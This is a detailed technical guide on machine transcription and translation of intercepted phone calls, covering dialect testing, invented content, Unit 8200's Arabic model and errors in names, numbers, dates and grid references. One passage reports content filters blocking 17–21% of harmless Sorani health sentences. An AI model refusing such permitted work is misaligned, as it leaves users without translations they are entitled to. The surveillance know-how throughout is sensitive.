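Suppose a man on a bad line says in Arabic, "Bring the figs to the farm on Friday." The word for "figs", *tīn*, differs from the word for "mud", *ṭīn*, only in the kind of "t" at the start. The recognizer computes a probability of 0.45 for "mud", 0.40 for "figs" and 0.15 for everything else, so it writes "mud".

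In a cascade, the translator receives only that word. It might give its English sentence a probability of 0.98, because "mud" is easy to translate. A system that kept every possible transcript would calculate the probability of an English translation y from the sound x like this:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(y | t)

Here t stands for each possible Arabic transcript. If no other transcript leads to the same English, the probability of the "mud" sentence is 0.45 × 0.98, or 0.44. The cascade's second program reports 0.98, a correct calculation that treats the transcript as certain. Even the full formula leaves out tone of voice, because it assumes that the translation depends only on the words.

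A direct system translates the audio without first choosing an Arabic word, so the sound can still influence the English. It might well write "figs", since people bring figs more often than mud. But the same bias would turn a real order for mud into one for figs. The system's probabilities also combine uncertainty about the sound with uncertainty about the English wording, so a low probability for "figs" could mean that the word was unclear or that "some figs" was nearly as good a translation.

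Operators can also ask a direct system for an Arabic transcript. The English may not have come from that transcript, because the model may produce the two texts in separate passes. If the two texts disagree, that is a good reason to play the recording.

| | Cascade | Direct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected words | Lost when the recognizer passes on one transcript | Lost when the model writes the English |
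| Tone and pauses | Mostly lost in the transcript | Available to the model, lost in the text |
| Text for a linguist to check | Arabic transcript | None, unless the operator requests one |
| Invention over silence | By the recognizer, then translated as real speech | Straight into English |

The cascade is usually the better choice for intercepts because its mistakes leave more evidence, though it is not necessarily more accurate. An agency with linguists to listen to important calls could run both systems and use the differences between their outputs to decide which calls the linguists should hear first.

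Each program added to a processing chain can introduce invented content. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* ran Google Translate's output through an open translation model. For well-supported languages, the results were mostly slight variations on the original sentences. Most of the poor results still somewhat resembled the source, but for two languages the model produced invented stories.

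### When a language model repairs the transcript first

Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript before translation. This is reasonable because recognizers make mistakes that are obvious from context, and a translator does better with a correct sentence than with a broken one.

The tests described earlier gave mixed results. Gemini's cleanup setting made dictated messages more accurate, but the score counted removing a false start as an improvement. The language model that Wang and colleagues used to correct speaker labels often deleted text until they trained it for the task. Such a model needs close supervision when it is used to change words, since it can delete text even when it is only supposed to relabel speakers.

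The basic problem is that most repair models receive only text, with no audio for checking whether a strange word was a recognition error or what the speaker actually said. Speakers who expect to be overheard sometimes use strange words on purpose.

In the call about the figs, the repair model receives "Bring the mud to the farm on Friday", which looks like a mistake and is one. The model can make the sentence sensible by adding one letter in Arabic script, which changes *ṭīn* ("mud") to *ṭaḥīn* ("flour").

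| Step | Text, given in English | Remaining sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Man on the phone | Bring the figs to the farm on Friday | The recording |
| Recognizer | Bring the mud to the farm on Friday | An odd word, with "figs" close behind in the saved scores |
| Repair | Bring the flour to the farm on Friday | None in the text |
| Translation | Bring the flour to the farm on Friday. | None in the text |
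| Summary | Caller orders flour for the farm, for delivery Friday | None in the text |

Each change affects one letter, and the translator makes no mistake. If "figs" is a code word for ammunition, a search for "figs" misses the call. The search would also have missed it if "mud" had been left unrepaired, but an analyst who came across that word would at least have wondered about it, whereas the repair hides the error.

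A repair model should therefore choose only among words the recognizer rated as likely. The method for reranking a recognizer's candidates, described earlier, keeps only tokens with at least 55% of the top token's probability. Applied to whole words, that rule keeps "figs", at 89% of the probability of "mud", and excludes "flour" unless its probability was at least 0.25. The model would then probably pick "figs", which is correct. That method and the limits Kumar and colleagues put on relabelling speakers both reduced errors. Neither result comes from transcripts of intercepted calls, but both support limiting what the model can change.

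Even the restricted model might have changed "mud" to "figs" if the man really had said "mud". Software should therefore keep the original transcript and highlight each changed word, and searches should cover both versions.

### Keeping the doubt in the translation

The simplest way to show doubt is to give the alternatives: "Bring the [figs or mud] to the farm on Friday." The recognizer has to supply both words. If the translator receives only a transcript in which the unclear word has been repaired to "flour", five different translation models will all write "flour", and their agreement will look like confirmation.

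Comparing translations is more useful for catching content that the translator itself invented. Guerreiro and colleagues found that sampling again could reverse the vast majority of ChatGPT's failures on damaged sentences, so translating the same sentence several times would probably expose many such failures as disagreements. They also tried replacing one M2M model's failed translations with another's. This worked less well for detached output, probably because the models shared training data. A second translation should therefore come from a different family of models.

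Translating into a second language might also help expose invented content. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 2,178 English sentences produced invented content when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in any one of the other languages tested. An agency could translate an Arabic call into English and French and look for content that appears in only one translation. But the paper did not test this check, and all its source sentences were in English.

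Gap marks are easy to use. The recognizer's software inserts "[unintelligible, 5 seconds]" wherever its scores are low or a detector finds no clear speech, and the translator must keep the mark in the English. A short program can count the marks in both texts and reject any translation that has lost one. This check misses a translator that keeps the mark but guesses the missing words in the text around it.

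Splitting the text at each gap and translating the pieces separately would stop the model from inventing words to fill the gap. But it would produce very short pieces, and Wu and colleagues found the highest failure rate in short texts. Splitting probably makes sense only where the gap is long and the speech on both sides contains full sentences.

The wording of a prompt affects how often language models add unwanted material to translations. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, gave 12 models 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs and used a simple program to look for explanations and wrong-language text. When simply asked to translate, Google's Gemma 3 added such material to 99.7% of its outputs. Adding the words "only output the target text" reduced this to 3.2%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate was 60.7% with a prompt that only labelled the two languages and 3.2% with the stricter one.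 Nine of the 12 models had rates of around 3% or 4% with the stricter prompt, so some of those cases may be false alarms by the detection program. The other three ranged from about 7% to 17%.

Qian and Scherrer treat all of this extra text as noise, which is sensible for scoring translations, but some of it is valuable to an analyst. By a rough estimate, 15% of the extra text was alternative translations. An agency that copies the strict prompt from an ordinary translation product may therefore be telling the model to leave out signs that a translation is uncertain. It is better to ask for the translation in one field and alternatives or notes in another. The notes also need checking. In one example, a model's note suggested that a "funeral concerto" might be a piece by Tchaikovsky, though nothing in the sentence supported that guess.

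Programs that strip out extra text need care for the same reason. In Qian and Scherrer's test data, the correct "clean" version of an off-topic answer is an empty string. If an agency's software applied that rule to a refusal, the analyst would see a blank line and might conclude that nobody had spoken. The software should write "not translated" instead.

An instruction to leave unclear passages in the original language is also worth adding, because untranslated Arabic in an English text is hard to overlook. The success of "only output the target text" doesn't show that this instruction works, because a model can follow that format rule without judging the source, but here it has to recognize which passages are unclear. The instruction is most likely to work on broken words and half-sentences, and less likely to work on a sentence like "Bring the flour to the farm", which looks clear. An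 agency can test it by deleting words from sentences whose translation it already knows.

Showing the Arabic and English side by side helps a linguist quickly find additions such as "North Korea". An analyst who cannot read Arabic can notice little more than that three Arabic words have become three lines of English. The Arabic column should contain the recognizer's first transcript as well as any repaired version, because the word "mud" would prompt a linguist to check the recording.

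## Choosing a translation system for a dialect or a low-resource language

A translation program's error rate depends heavily on the language. Vendors usually quote a single score for "Arabic" or "Persian", based mostly on formal writing, so a buyer can learn little from it about Gazan speech, Iraqi slang or colloquial Kabul Dari.

### What a single score leaves out

Translation models learn mainly from parallel text, which pairs sentences with human translations. Plenty exists for formal Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, but almost none for Arabic telephone calls. A source quoted in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* says that spoken Arabic is scarce online because people do not post transcripts of their calls or WhatsApp chats. Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers, yet Rahman (2026) reports in *Benchmarking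 Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* that no collection of conversational Pashto exists for testing speech recognizers.

Dialects also differ from the formal language in small ways that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Formal Arabic puts "not" before the verb, but a Palestinian can negate *biddi* ("I want") by adding one consonant at the end (*biddīsh*, "I don't want"). This ending rarely appears in newspapers.

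Dialects have no standard spelling, so people write them by ear. An Iraqi may write the greeting *shlōnak* ("how are you") as one word or two, with or without an extra letter at the front. Each spelling therefore appears in the training text less often than the word does across all its spellings.

Tokenization makes this worse. The software splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that favors strings common in the training text. A common English word is usually one token, but a Pashto word or an unusual dialect spelling may become four or five. The model has rarely seen those tokens together, and two spellings of the same word may share few of them.

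Speakers also mix languages. Palestinians often call a military checkpoint a *maḥsūm*, from Hebrew. In Arabic letters, the word is spelled the same as the formal Arabic word for "settled", so a system could translate "the checkpoint is closed" as a sentence about a settled matter.

Varied spelling also distorts the scores for translation into dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested more than 15 language models on formal Arabic and 15 dialects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored only 23.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, when it translated into Egyptian. But in a manual check of 100 Egyptian sentences, its accuracy was 96 out of 100. COMET, which scores translations with a trained model, gave higher scores to formal Arabic even when the task called for dialect, so a buyer who relies on it could reject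 the better system.

### Results by language

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and five language models on 2,100 written sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic. The table shows the highest and lowest BLEU scores for translation into English. The researchers treat 30 as roughly the lowest usable score.

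| Source language | Highest BLEU | Lowest BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (formal) | 46.6 | 40.4 |
| Farsi | 43.8 | 36.0 |
| Pashto | 43.5 | 32.4 |
| Kurdish (Kurmanji) | 42.8 | 29.9 |
| Dari | 42.0 | 34.7 |
| Somali | 39.7 | 26.0 |
| Russian | 38.9 | 34.4 |
| Kurdish (Sorani) | 37.6 | 21.0 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 31.4 | 14.0 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 27.4 | 15.9 |

The choice of system matters much more for Sorani and Tigrinya than for Russian or formal Arabic. The language models in the test included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

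Most of the sentences here came from Wikipedia and medical papers, and Dari and Farsi are closest in formal writing, which may be why Dari looks almost as easy as Farsi. *APARSIN* (2026), a test of 14 Iranic languages, dialects and accents, found large gaps between standard Persian and the other varieties.

The seven systems scored much lower on Farsi conversation than on formal text. They scored between 30.0 and 45.9 on scientific sentences and between 22.7 and 27.4 on medical conversations, though the test had only 104 conversational sentences. Spanish scores fell by a similar amount, so part of the drop probably comes from the measure, since people can translate casual speech in many ways. The systems may also have trained on some of the scientific text, which is public. An agency should therefore not expect a system to match its overall Farsi score on telephone calls.

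Bansal and colleagues also had four people compare English output with correct English translations. Critical errors, which include invented content and misleading mistranslations, appeared in 11.3% of Microsoft's translations of 168 Eritrean Tigrinya sentences and 6.6% of Gemini's. For Hindi, none of the four people found critical errors in more than 2.4% of the sentences.

The same study found two problems that a buyer might not think to test for. OpenAI's content filters blocked between 17% and 21% of the Sorani sentences, depending on the model, although the text was about public health. This lowered the models' scores, and intercepted threats would presumably trigger the filters more often. Quality can also drop sharply after an update. Google's BLEU score for Somali was 37.6 in 2023, 20.0 in 2025 and 39.7 in 2026.

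**Arabic dialects.** Most of the models that Jon and colleagues tested translated dialect into English well, and their scores varied less than when they translated English into dialect. Jais-2-70B, a model built for Arabic, had the best score on every test set. These results are encouraging for everyday talk, but the test includes sentences as simple as "How much is the breakfast?", and it may have been in the models' training data. The team also shortened any output more than five times as long as its source, so the scores understate the damage from repetition loops.

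**Spoken Pashto.** The score of 43.5 for written Pashto doesn't matter if the speech recognizer gives the translation system the wrong words. When Rahman set Whisper to Pashto, its seven versions had word error rates between 90% and 297% on one set of recordings. None of them wrote recognizable Pashto script for more than 0.8% of the recordings. The large versions mostly wrote the kind of script used for Arabic, Dari and Urdu, without the letters unique to Pashto. A translation system could easily misidentify that text as Dari and produce fluent English from it. Three recognizers from Meta wrote Pashto script at least 93% of the time and had error rates of 44% to 48%. All these recordings were of people reading aloud, and Rahman estimates that even a specialized recognizer with an error rate of 35% would get 46% to 64% of the words wrong in conversation.

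A 2025 review by linguists also found the greatest weakness in Pashto and Sorani. For Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani. One Sorani linguist called some of the output "complete nonsense". But the linguists were rating answers to questions that refugees ask, such as how to enroll a child in school, so the review gives no error rate for translation. Respond Crisis Translation also provides human translators and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. The review's comparison of the linguists with an AI judge is still useful to buyers. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, while the AI judge flagged 159. The linguists often marked a question of fairness "unsure", which the AI judge never did.

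### Slang, military terms and code words

A translation can be fluent and match every word of the source but still miss what the speaker meant, and a check for invented content would not catch this error.

**Slang** has a meaning that most people in the area know. The Iraqi greeting *shlōnak* comes from words meaning "what is your color", so a program without Iraqi training data could translate it as a question about color. Russian soldiers call a dead comrade a "200" and a wounded one a "300". "We have two 200s" is a correct translation, but an analyst who doesn't know the slang might think it refers to equipment. The Russian score in the table comes from pandemic texts, so it doesn't show how well systems handle such speech.

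**Military terms** have fixed meanings that a dictionary can list. *AI Translation of the Gaza-Israel War Terminology* (Al-Jarf, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on 250 terms from news reports. The two systems gave the same correct translation for 58% of the Arabic terms and 38% of the English ones. In Arabic, Google translated "mortar", the weapon, as the building material, and "chief of staff" as "head of workers". Copilot translated "carpet bombing" as the bombing of carpets.

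These percentages are not error rates for intercepts, because Al-Jarf entered most of the terms without a sentence around them, and context would often have shown which kind of mortar was meant. Only about 88 of the terms were translated from Arabic, the direction that matters most to an agency that reads English. Context would not help much with some of these. One literally means "thorns of the sea" and refers to naval mines. Another, "whitewashing the prisons", means freeing everyone in them, but an English reader would probably think of a cover-up.

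*Replacing the Irreplaceable* (Alfaify, 2025) collects mistranslations of posts made on X during the same war, including mistranslated cultural references and errors with serious consequences. Alfaify chose the examples to illustrate errors like these, so they do not show how common such errors are.

**Code words** have meanings that only a few people have agreed on. If two men use "figs" for ammunition, no translation model can learn that from public text. A model might guess it from context, but guessing is dangerous because most people who mention figs mean the fruit. The translation should keep "figs". An analyst can add the suspected meaning in a separate note, with the supporting calls and the date, since groups change their codes.

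### Which remedies work

**Training on similar speech** has the best evidence, though the gains can be smaller than published results suggest. One Pashto recognizer fine-tuned from Whisper had a published error rate of 14%, but Rahman measured 35% on a later release of the same collection and 59% on an unrelated one. Another recognizer's published rate of 13.96% was apparently the share of wrong characters, since the share of wrong words was 35.4%. A third, trained on audio with added noise and altered speed, scored 35.1% on both collections. An agency that cannot collect much speech could at least alter its recordings in the same way.

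A model trained for one dialect may not work well for neighboring dialects. Nile-Chat, a model for Egyptian and Sudanese Arabic, wrote in those dialects even when Jon and colleagues asked for others. A general label such as "Arabic model" doesn't guarantee good results either. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that three smaller Arabic-focused models did worse than similar models on questions about culture, and that a few translations included extra text.

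Larger general models sometimes translate better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Jais-2 scored 25.4 on BLEU when translating into Arabic, and the 8-billion version scored 14.5. But Command A Translate, with 111 billion parameters, scored only 8.7. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 barely beat its mini version on Pashto, 40.6 to 40.2, and Google Translate beat both. For Ethiopian Tigrinya, GPT-5.4 and Gemini beat Google. Testing several systems on the language in question makes more sense than buying the largest.

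**Identifying the dialect first** helps when a model has to write in that dialect. When Jon and colleagues named the dialect in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score rose from 5.4 to 20.9 for Palestinian and from 5.9 to 14.6 for Iraqi. They did not name the dialect when translating into English, the direction used for intercepts, so it may help there too but is untested.

A wrong language or dialect label can also do harm. Google's Gemma 3 labelled many sentences from other dialects as Lebanese. Whisper large-v3 has a label for Pashto, but *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) reports that the model never applied it to Pashto audio. An agency that sorts calls with Whisper would therefore send its Pashto calls to the wrong translator. A linguist should check the software's labels on a sample of calls. Country names are also too coarse as dialect labels, because many countries have several dialects.

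**Translating dialect into formal Arabic first** may add errors, even though systems handle formal Arabic best. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested this on exam questions, using English as a bridge between dialect and formal Arabic, and suggests that mistakes in the English caused further mistakes in the Arabic.

The evidence for **glossaries** is only indirect. Many of the mistakes Al-Jarf recorded involve terms with an accepted translation, which a glossary could supply. But a program that replaces words automatically would create new errors, such as turning a builder's mortar into a weapon. A safer design leaves the translation alone and shows the glossary entry beside it.

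### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The main public case of training on intercepted speech comes from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. +972 Magazine reports that the unit trained a large language model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The Jerusalem Post adds that the training covered Lebanese dialects. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a lecture that existing models could process only formal Arabic. That was a fair reason to start the project soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, but it is a weaker one now that public models translate simple dialect sentences well.

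+972 Magazine could not establish whether the unit had put the model into use. *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), a New York Times article of April 25, gives a fuller account of how such a tool performed. Officers told the reporters that an Arabic chatbot, probably based on the same model, could tell Lebanese dialects apart, which helped the officers judge public reaction after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. The chatbot sometimes failed to recognize recent slang and English words written in Arabic letters, so officers who knew the dialects had to correct its work.

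These statements come from the organization that built the tool and include no error rates. The admission about slang is more credible than the praise, because the officers had no obvious reason to invent it. It is also plausible because a model's training text stops at some date and so lacks words coined later.

Critics object to the training data on privacy grounds. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the unit was using highly personal information from people "not suspected of any crime" to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Nadim Nashif of the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh called the practice a violation of human rights. The unit could not easily remove innocent people's calls, because they contain the everyday speech needed to train the model. One source described a call about meeting outside a school as worthless for intelligence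 but "gold" for training. The Israeli military did not answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee its use of such tools to ensure accuracy.

Training on real calls may also create a new kind of invented content. Translation models sometimes repeat memorized sentences, so one trained on intercepts could fill a gap in one call with a name or a meeting place from another person's call.

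### Qualifying a system for one dialect

1. Define the dialect by place and type of speaker, such as young men in Gaza City on mobile phones. "Arabic" is too broad.
2. Have two linguists from that area transcribe and translate about 300 randomly chosen sentences from recent calls. Keep these sentences away from vendors, so that no system can train on them.
3. Check that the software identifies the language correctly and writes it in the right script. If it fails here, stop.
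4. Run at least two systems, with and without the dialect named in the prompt. Test them on the linguists' transcripts and again on the speech recognizer's, to see which program causes the errors.
5. Have the linguists count sentences whose meaning is seriously wrong. Decide beforehand how many are acceptable. Even if they find none in 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sentences.
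6. Test slang, military terms, dialect negation and borrowed words on a separate list. For code words, check only that the system keeps the literal word.
7. Repeat the test after every software update, and add new slang to the list every few months.

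## Checking names, numbers, dates and coordinates

Much of the value of an intercept lies in a few details, such as who is coming, how many, when and where. Speech recognizers and machine translators get these details wrong more often than ordinary words, even in languages they handle well.

### Why these items fail

Context helps a recognizer restore a muffled "the" in "bring the trucks". It helps much less with the driver's name or the number of trucks, because many names and numbers would fit the sentence. These words are also short, so one unclear syllable can turn "fourteen" into "forty".

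Most names are also rare in the training data. A recognizer may leave out a rare word or replace it with a more common one that sounds similar, as *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) explains. The replacement for a name may well be another name.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, tested three speech recognizers on recordings of English read aloud. On audiobooks, one missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On a second collection with more names and numbers, the same recognizer missed 3.2% of common words and 66.7% of very rare ones, though that collection had only 60 very rare words. Some of these misses are harmless differences in spelling, such as "himself" for "hisself".

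Overall error rates barely reflect mistakes in names because names make up so little of the text. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, only 183 of 10,776 words belonged to names. The recognizer Deepgram got 81.4% of those right, compared with 91.1% of other words, but the gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its word error rate. Deepgram was the only system with a gap clearly larger than chance, and the researchers had not used its option for adding special vocabulary. The names, such as Maria, were also fairly easy.

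### Entity error rate

Researchers call names, places, dates and quantities "entities" and score them separately. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) defines the entity error rate (EER) as the share of entities in the reference text that the recognizer did not get completely right:

EER = 1 − (entities with every word correct / entities in the reference text)

*Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) counts words instead. Its named entity error rate (NEER) adds the substituted and deleted words within entities and divides by the number of entity words:

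NEER = (S_E + D_E) / N_E

Suppose a man says, "Tell Omar Haddad to bring forty rifles to Tal Afar on Thursday," and the transcript reads, "Tell Omar Hamdan to bring fourteen rifles to Tal Afar on Thursday." Two of the twelve words are wrong, so the word error rate is 17%. Both errors fall among the six words that belong to entities, so the NEER is 33%. Two of the four entities contain a mistake, so the EER is 50%. The EER is the most useful of the three for intelligence work, because one wrong word in a name can identify the wrong man.

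Neither entity score would change if the recognizer added "with Abu Salim" to the end of the sentence. A buyer should therefore also ask for precision, the share of entities in the output that match the recording. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) points out that entity scores also ignore verbs, so changing "tell" to "don't tell" would not lower them.

Somebody has to mark the entities before a program can score them. Capital letters are a poor guide even in English, where Mansoor and colleagues found that only 156 of 327 words capitalized mid-sentence were names. *REBEAL* (2026) tested capital letters for picking out name errors among translation errors that people had already marked. The rule was right 64% of the time overall, but never for one language pair. Arabic has no capitals, so a linguist should mark the entities in an Arabic test set.

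### Results in speech and translation

Error rates on Arabic speech vary by type of entity. In *CV-18 NER* (2026), a medium-sized Whisper model trained to find entities had error rates of 31% for dates, 37% for numbers, and 42% for countries and cities. The rate for other locations, such as rivers and mountains, was 108%, but it is based on only about 60 examples. These rates also count items that the model put in the wrong category, so they do not measure transcription mistakes alone.

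Telephone calls cause similar trouble. In *Auto Review* (2025), software extracted details such as the agent's name and a reference number from 9,456 calls about patients' insurance benefits. People had to correct 10% to 13% of the values in the fields that failed most often. The causes included background noise and similar-sounding names.

Air traffic control is a good test because every instruction should name an aircraft by its callsign. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured a word error rate of 14.85% for a Whisper model tuned for this traffic. Many of the errors were in long callsigns and place names. The team also had a language model rewrite the training transcripts as short captions. Only 71% of the captions mentioned the callsign, and the captions kept only 52% of the numbers. In a hand check of 25 captions, 96% had the correct callsign, so the model probably left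 out far more callsigns than it changed. An agency that summarizes intercepts with a language model should therefore copy names and numbers from the transcript into separate fields first.

Translation can introduce errors into numbers that the recognizer got right. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on ten types of number in Chinese and English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had error rates as high as 20% on numbers with large units such as "million". According to *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), most models in that test averaged a little over 90% accuracy, and the larger Llama was worse than the small one at ratios and formulas. These models are now old, and stronger ones probably make fewer mistakes.

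Translators sometimes change the unit as well. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from Danish translations of test questions, in which 2 miles became 3 km and 200 acres became 200 hectares, an area about 2.5 times as large. A translation model should be instructed to keep the original number and unit. If the analyst needs a conversion, a separate program can add it.

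### Names

Arabic script normally omits short vowels and doubled consonants, and *Automatic Romanization of Arabic Bibliographic Records* (2021) describes supplying them as the main challenge in writing Arabic in Latin letters. The three letters *ḥ-s-n*, for example, can be Hasan or Hassan. English spelling also loses distinctions that Arabic makes. *Sālim* and *Salīm* are spelled differently in Arabic, but both can become "Salim". In Arabic, a silent last letter distinguishes the name Amr from Omar, so omitting it changes Amr to Omar.

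Many Arabic names are also ordinary words. A program can translate the name of the Syrian town al-Bab as "the door", and a search for the town will then miss the message.

**One person can end up with several records.** In 2011 Russia's security service warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who helped bomb the Boston Marathon two years later. The FBI's English translation spelled his surname "Tsarnayev", and the Russian memo gave two possible birth dates, both wrong. A joint review by four Inspectors General (2014) found that he later had four watchlist records in the border database, one for each combination of two spellings and two dates. None matched the FBI's own record, which had the right name and date. The FBI said there is no standard way to write Cyrillic names in Roman letters.

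The FBI's correct record of Tsarnaev alerted a border officer when he flew to Russia in 2012, but airport staff treated him as a low priority and did not inspect him, so misspelling alone does not explain why he escaped scrutiny. A misspelling had a more direct effect in the case of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner in 2009. It initially led the State Department to believe he had no valid US visa, according to a White House review quoted in Talking Points Memo's *State Dept. Didn’t Think Abdulmutallab Had Visa*.

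**Different people can be mistaken for one person.** The CIA seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, and held him in Afghanistan for months. The CIA Inspector General reported that the agency had wrongly believed he was an al-Qaeda terrorist with a false German passport. UPI's *54 countries collaborated with CIA* attributes the detention to the similarity between his name and that of a suspect named al-Masri, and notes that the two names are spelled the same in Arabic script. The original script would therefore not have distinguished the two men.

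In 2004 the CIA detained Gul Rahman because he had the same name as a suspect. It kept him in solitary confinement for a month after realizing the mistake, according to The Intercept (2014). That article was a correction, because its author had previously confused him with another Gul Rahman, who died in CIA custody in 2002. Software caused neither mistake, but it can produce variant spellings and false matches much faster than people can.

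**A speech recognizer can replace a rare name with a common one.** An agency can reduce such errors by giving the recognizer a list of names it is likely to hear. Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing*, cut the error rate on names by up to half this way in tests on English audiobooks. But a list of suspects also makes the recognizer more likely to write a suspect's name when a caller mentions a similar name. It is safer to transcribe the call with and without the list and have a linguist replay the audio for any name that appears only when the list is used.

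Cleaning up a transcript with a language model can also introduce errors in names. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a language model that corrected Mandarin transcripts without any checks lowered the share of correct nouns from 79% to 55%. Adding several checks, including a final verification of each answer, raised it to 81%.

### Numbers

Arabic puts the units before the tens, so 25 is *khamsa wa-ʿishrīn*, "five and twenty". If a radio cuts off the first word, the listener hears 20. A program that writes the digits in spoken order produces 52. Arabic also uses an ending to mark two of something. *Alf* is 1,000 and *alfayn* is 2,000, so losing the ending halves the number.

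People often read long numbers aloud in groups. On American police radio, "fourteen twelve" can identify the unit that patrols beat 1412, as *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) explains. A recognizer might write 1412, 14 12 or 14:12, and a translator could mistake 14:12 for a time. In English, "seventy five" can mean 75 or 70 followed by 5. The transcript should keep the speaker's pauses and number words, with the digits in a separate field.

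Large numbers are difficult to translate when the two languages group them differently. Chinese has a word for 10,000, *wàn*, so a translator has to turn "30 *wàn*" into 300,000. Speakers in Pakistan use *lakh* for 100,000 and *crore* for 10 million. The Arabic words for million and billion, *milyōn* and *milyār*, differ mainly in their last sounds. Iranians often quote prices in tomans, each worth ten rials, and may leave out the unit.

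### Dates

Iran uses the Solar Hijri calendar, whose year starts at the spring equinox. The Islamic calendar counts from the same event, Muhammad's move to Medina, but is lunar, so its year is about eleven days shorter. A note dated 15/3/1405 was therefore written on June 5, 2026 if the date is Solar Hijri, or in early December 1984 if it is Islamic.

Miao, Fu and Wei (2025), in *SPAN*, asked six language models from 2024 and early 2025 to count forward or back from a date and convert the result to another calendar. The test covered the Persian and Islamic calendars and three others, and the models averaged 34.5% accuracy. All six were worse at converting dates into the Gregorian calendar, the direction an English-speaking analyst needs, than out of it. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 59.3%. GPT-4o scored 95.3% when it wrote code that called a conversion program.

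Newer models probably do better, but a conversion program is easy to run and follows fixed rules, so there is little reason to have a model convert dates. The program still needs the right calendar. Even then, an Islamic date can be off by a day, because some authorities start the month when someone sights the new moon. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system about Islam, converts dates by fixed rules and includes a warning about this possible error.

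Relative dates can be wrong by a day even when every word is translated correctly. In traditional Arabic usage the day begins at sunset, so *laylat al-khamīs*, literally "the night of Thursday", means Wednesday night. A translator will probably write "Thursday night", which is 24 hours later. Some speakers do mean Thursday evening, so a linguist needs to know how people in the area use the phrase. Most Persian weekday names combine a number with the word for Saturday. Thursday is *panjshanbeh*, "five-Saturday", and if the first syllable is lost, it becomes *shanbeh*, Saturday.

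The date meant by "tomorrow" depends on when the call took place. If the system stores the time in UTC, a call at 1 a.m. in Baghdad has the previous day's date, and "tomorrow" is calculated a day early. The English translation should keep the speaker's words and give the calculated date in brackets.

### Grid references

In the Military Grid Reference System, which US and NATO forces use, two letters identify a square 100 km wide, and the digits after them give a position inside it. The first half of the digits gives the distance east from the square's southwest corner, and the second half the distance north. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, two digits locate a point to within 10 km, and a reference can have up to ten digits. Eight digits locate a point to within 10 m.

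The reference 4512 7830, for example, means 45.12 km east and 78.30 km north. The table shows what happens when one digit in the first half is too high by one.

| Wrong digit | Reference becomes | Point moves east by |
|---|---|---|
| First | **5**512 7830 | 10 km |
| Second | 4**6**12 7830 | 1 km |
| Third | 45**2**2 7830 | 100 m |
| Fourth | 451**3** 7830 | 10 m |

The same errors in the second half move the point north by the same distances. Many errors change a digit by more than one. The Arabic words for seven and nine, *sabʿa* and *tisʿa*, sound similar, and confusing them in the first digit moves the point 20 km. Misreading a digit in a page image has the same effect.

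If a recognizer gets 1% of digits wrong and the errors are independent, the share of eight-digit references with at least one error is:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

With a 1% error rate per digit, about 2% of eight-digit grid references would have an error in the first digit of the easting or northing (1 − 0.99²), which usually puts the point at least 10 km away. People do better on clear recordings. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a human error rate of 0.1% on digits, which would leave an error in about 0.8% of references. Real errors tend to cluster, because one fade can cover several digits. At the same error rate per digit, clustering would mean that fewer references contain an error, but more of those contain several.

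A grid reference with an odd number of digits is always wrong, so software should reject it instead of guessing the missing digit. This check won't catch an error where the recognizer drops one digit and adds another, because the count is still even. MapTools' *A Quick Guide to Using MGRS Coordinates* warns that slipping a digit to the left or right gives a very different position, and that nothing looks wrong until someone plots it.

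### Checking a critical item

A linguist should replay every name, number, date and coordinate that will go into a report. Ideally, the linguist writes down what the speaker said before looking at the machine's version, which can influence what a listener hears. If the audio is too poor to tell what was said, the report should show the doubt, as in "14 or 40 rifles".

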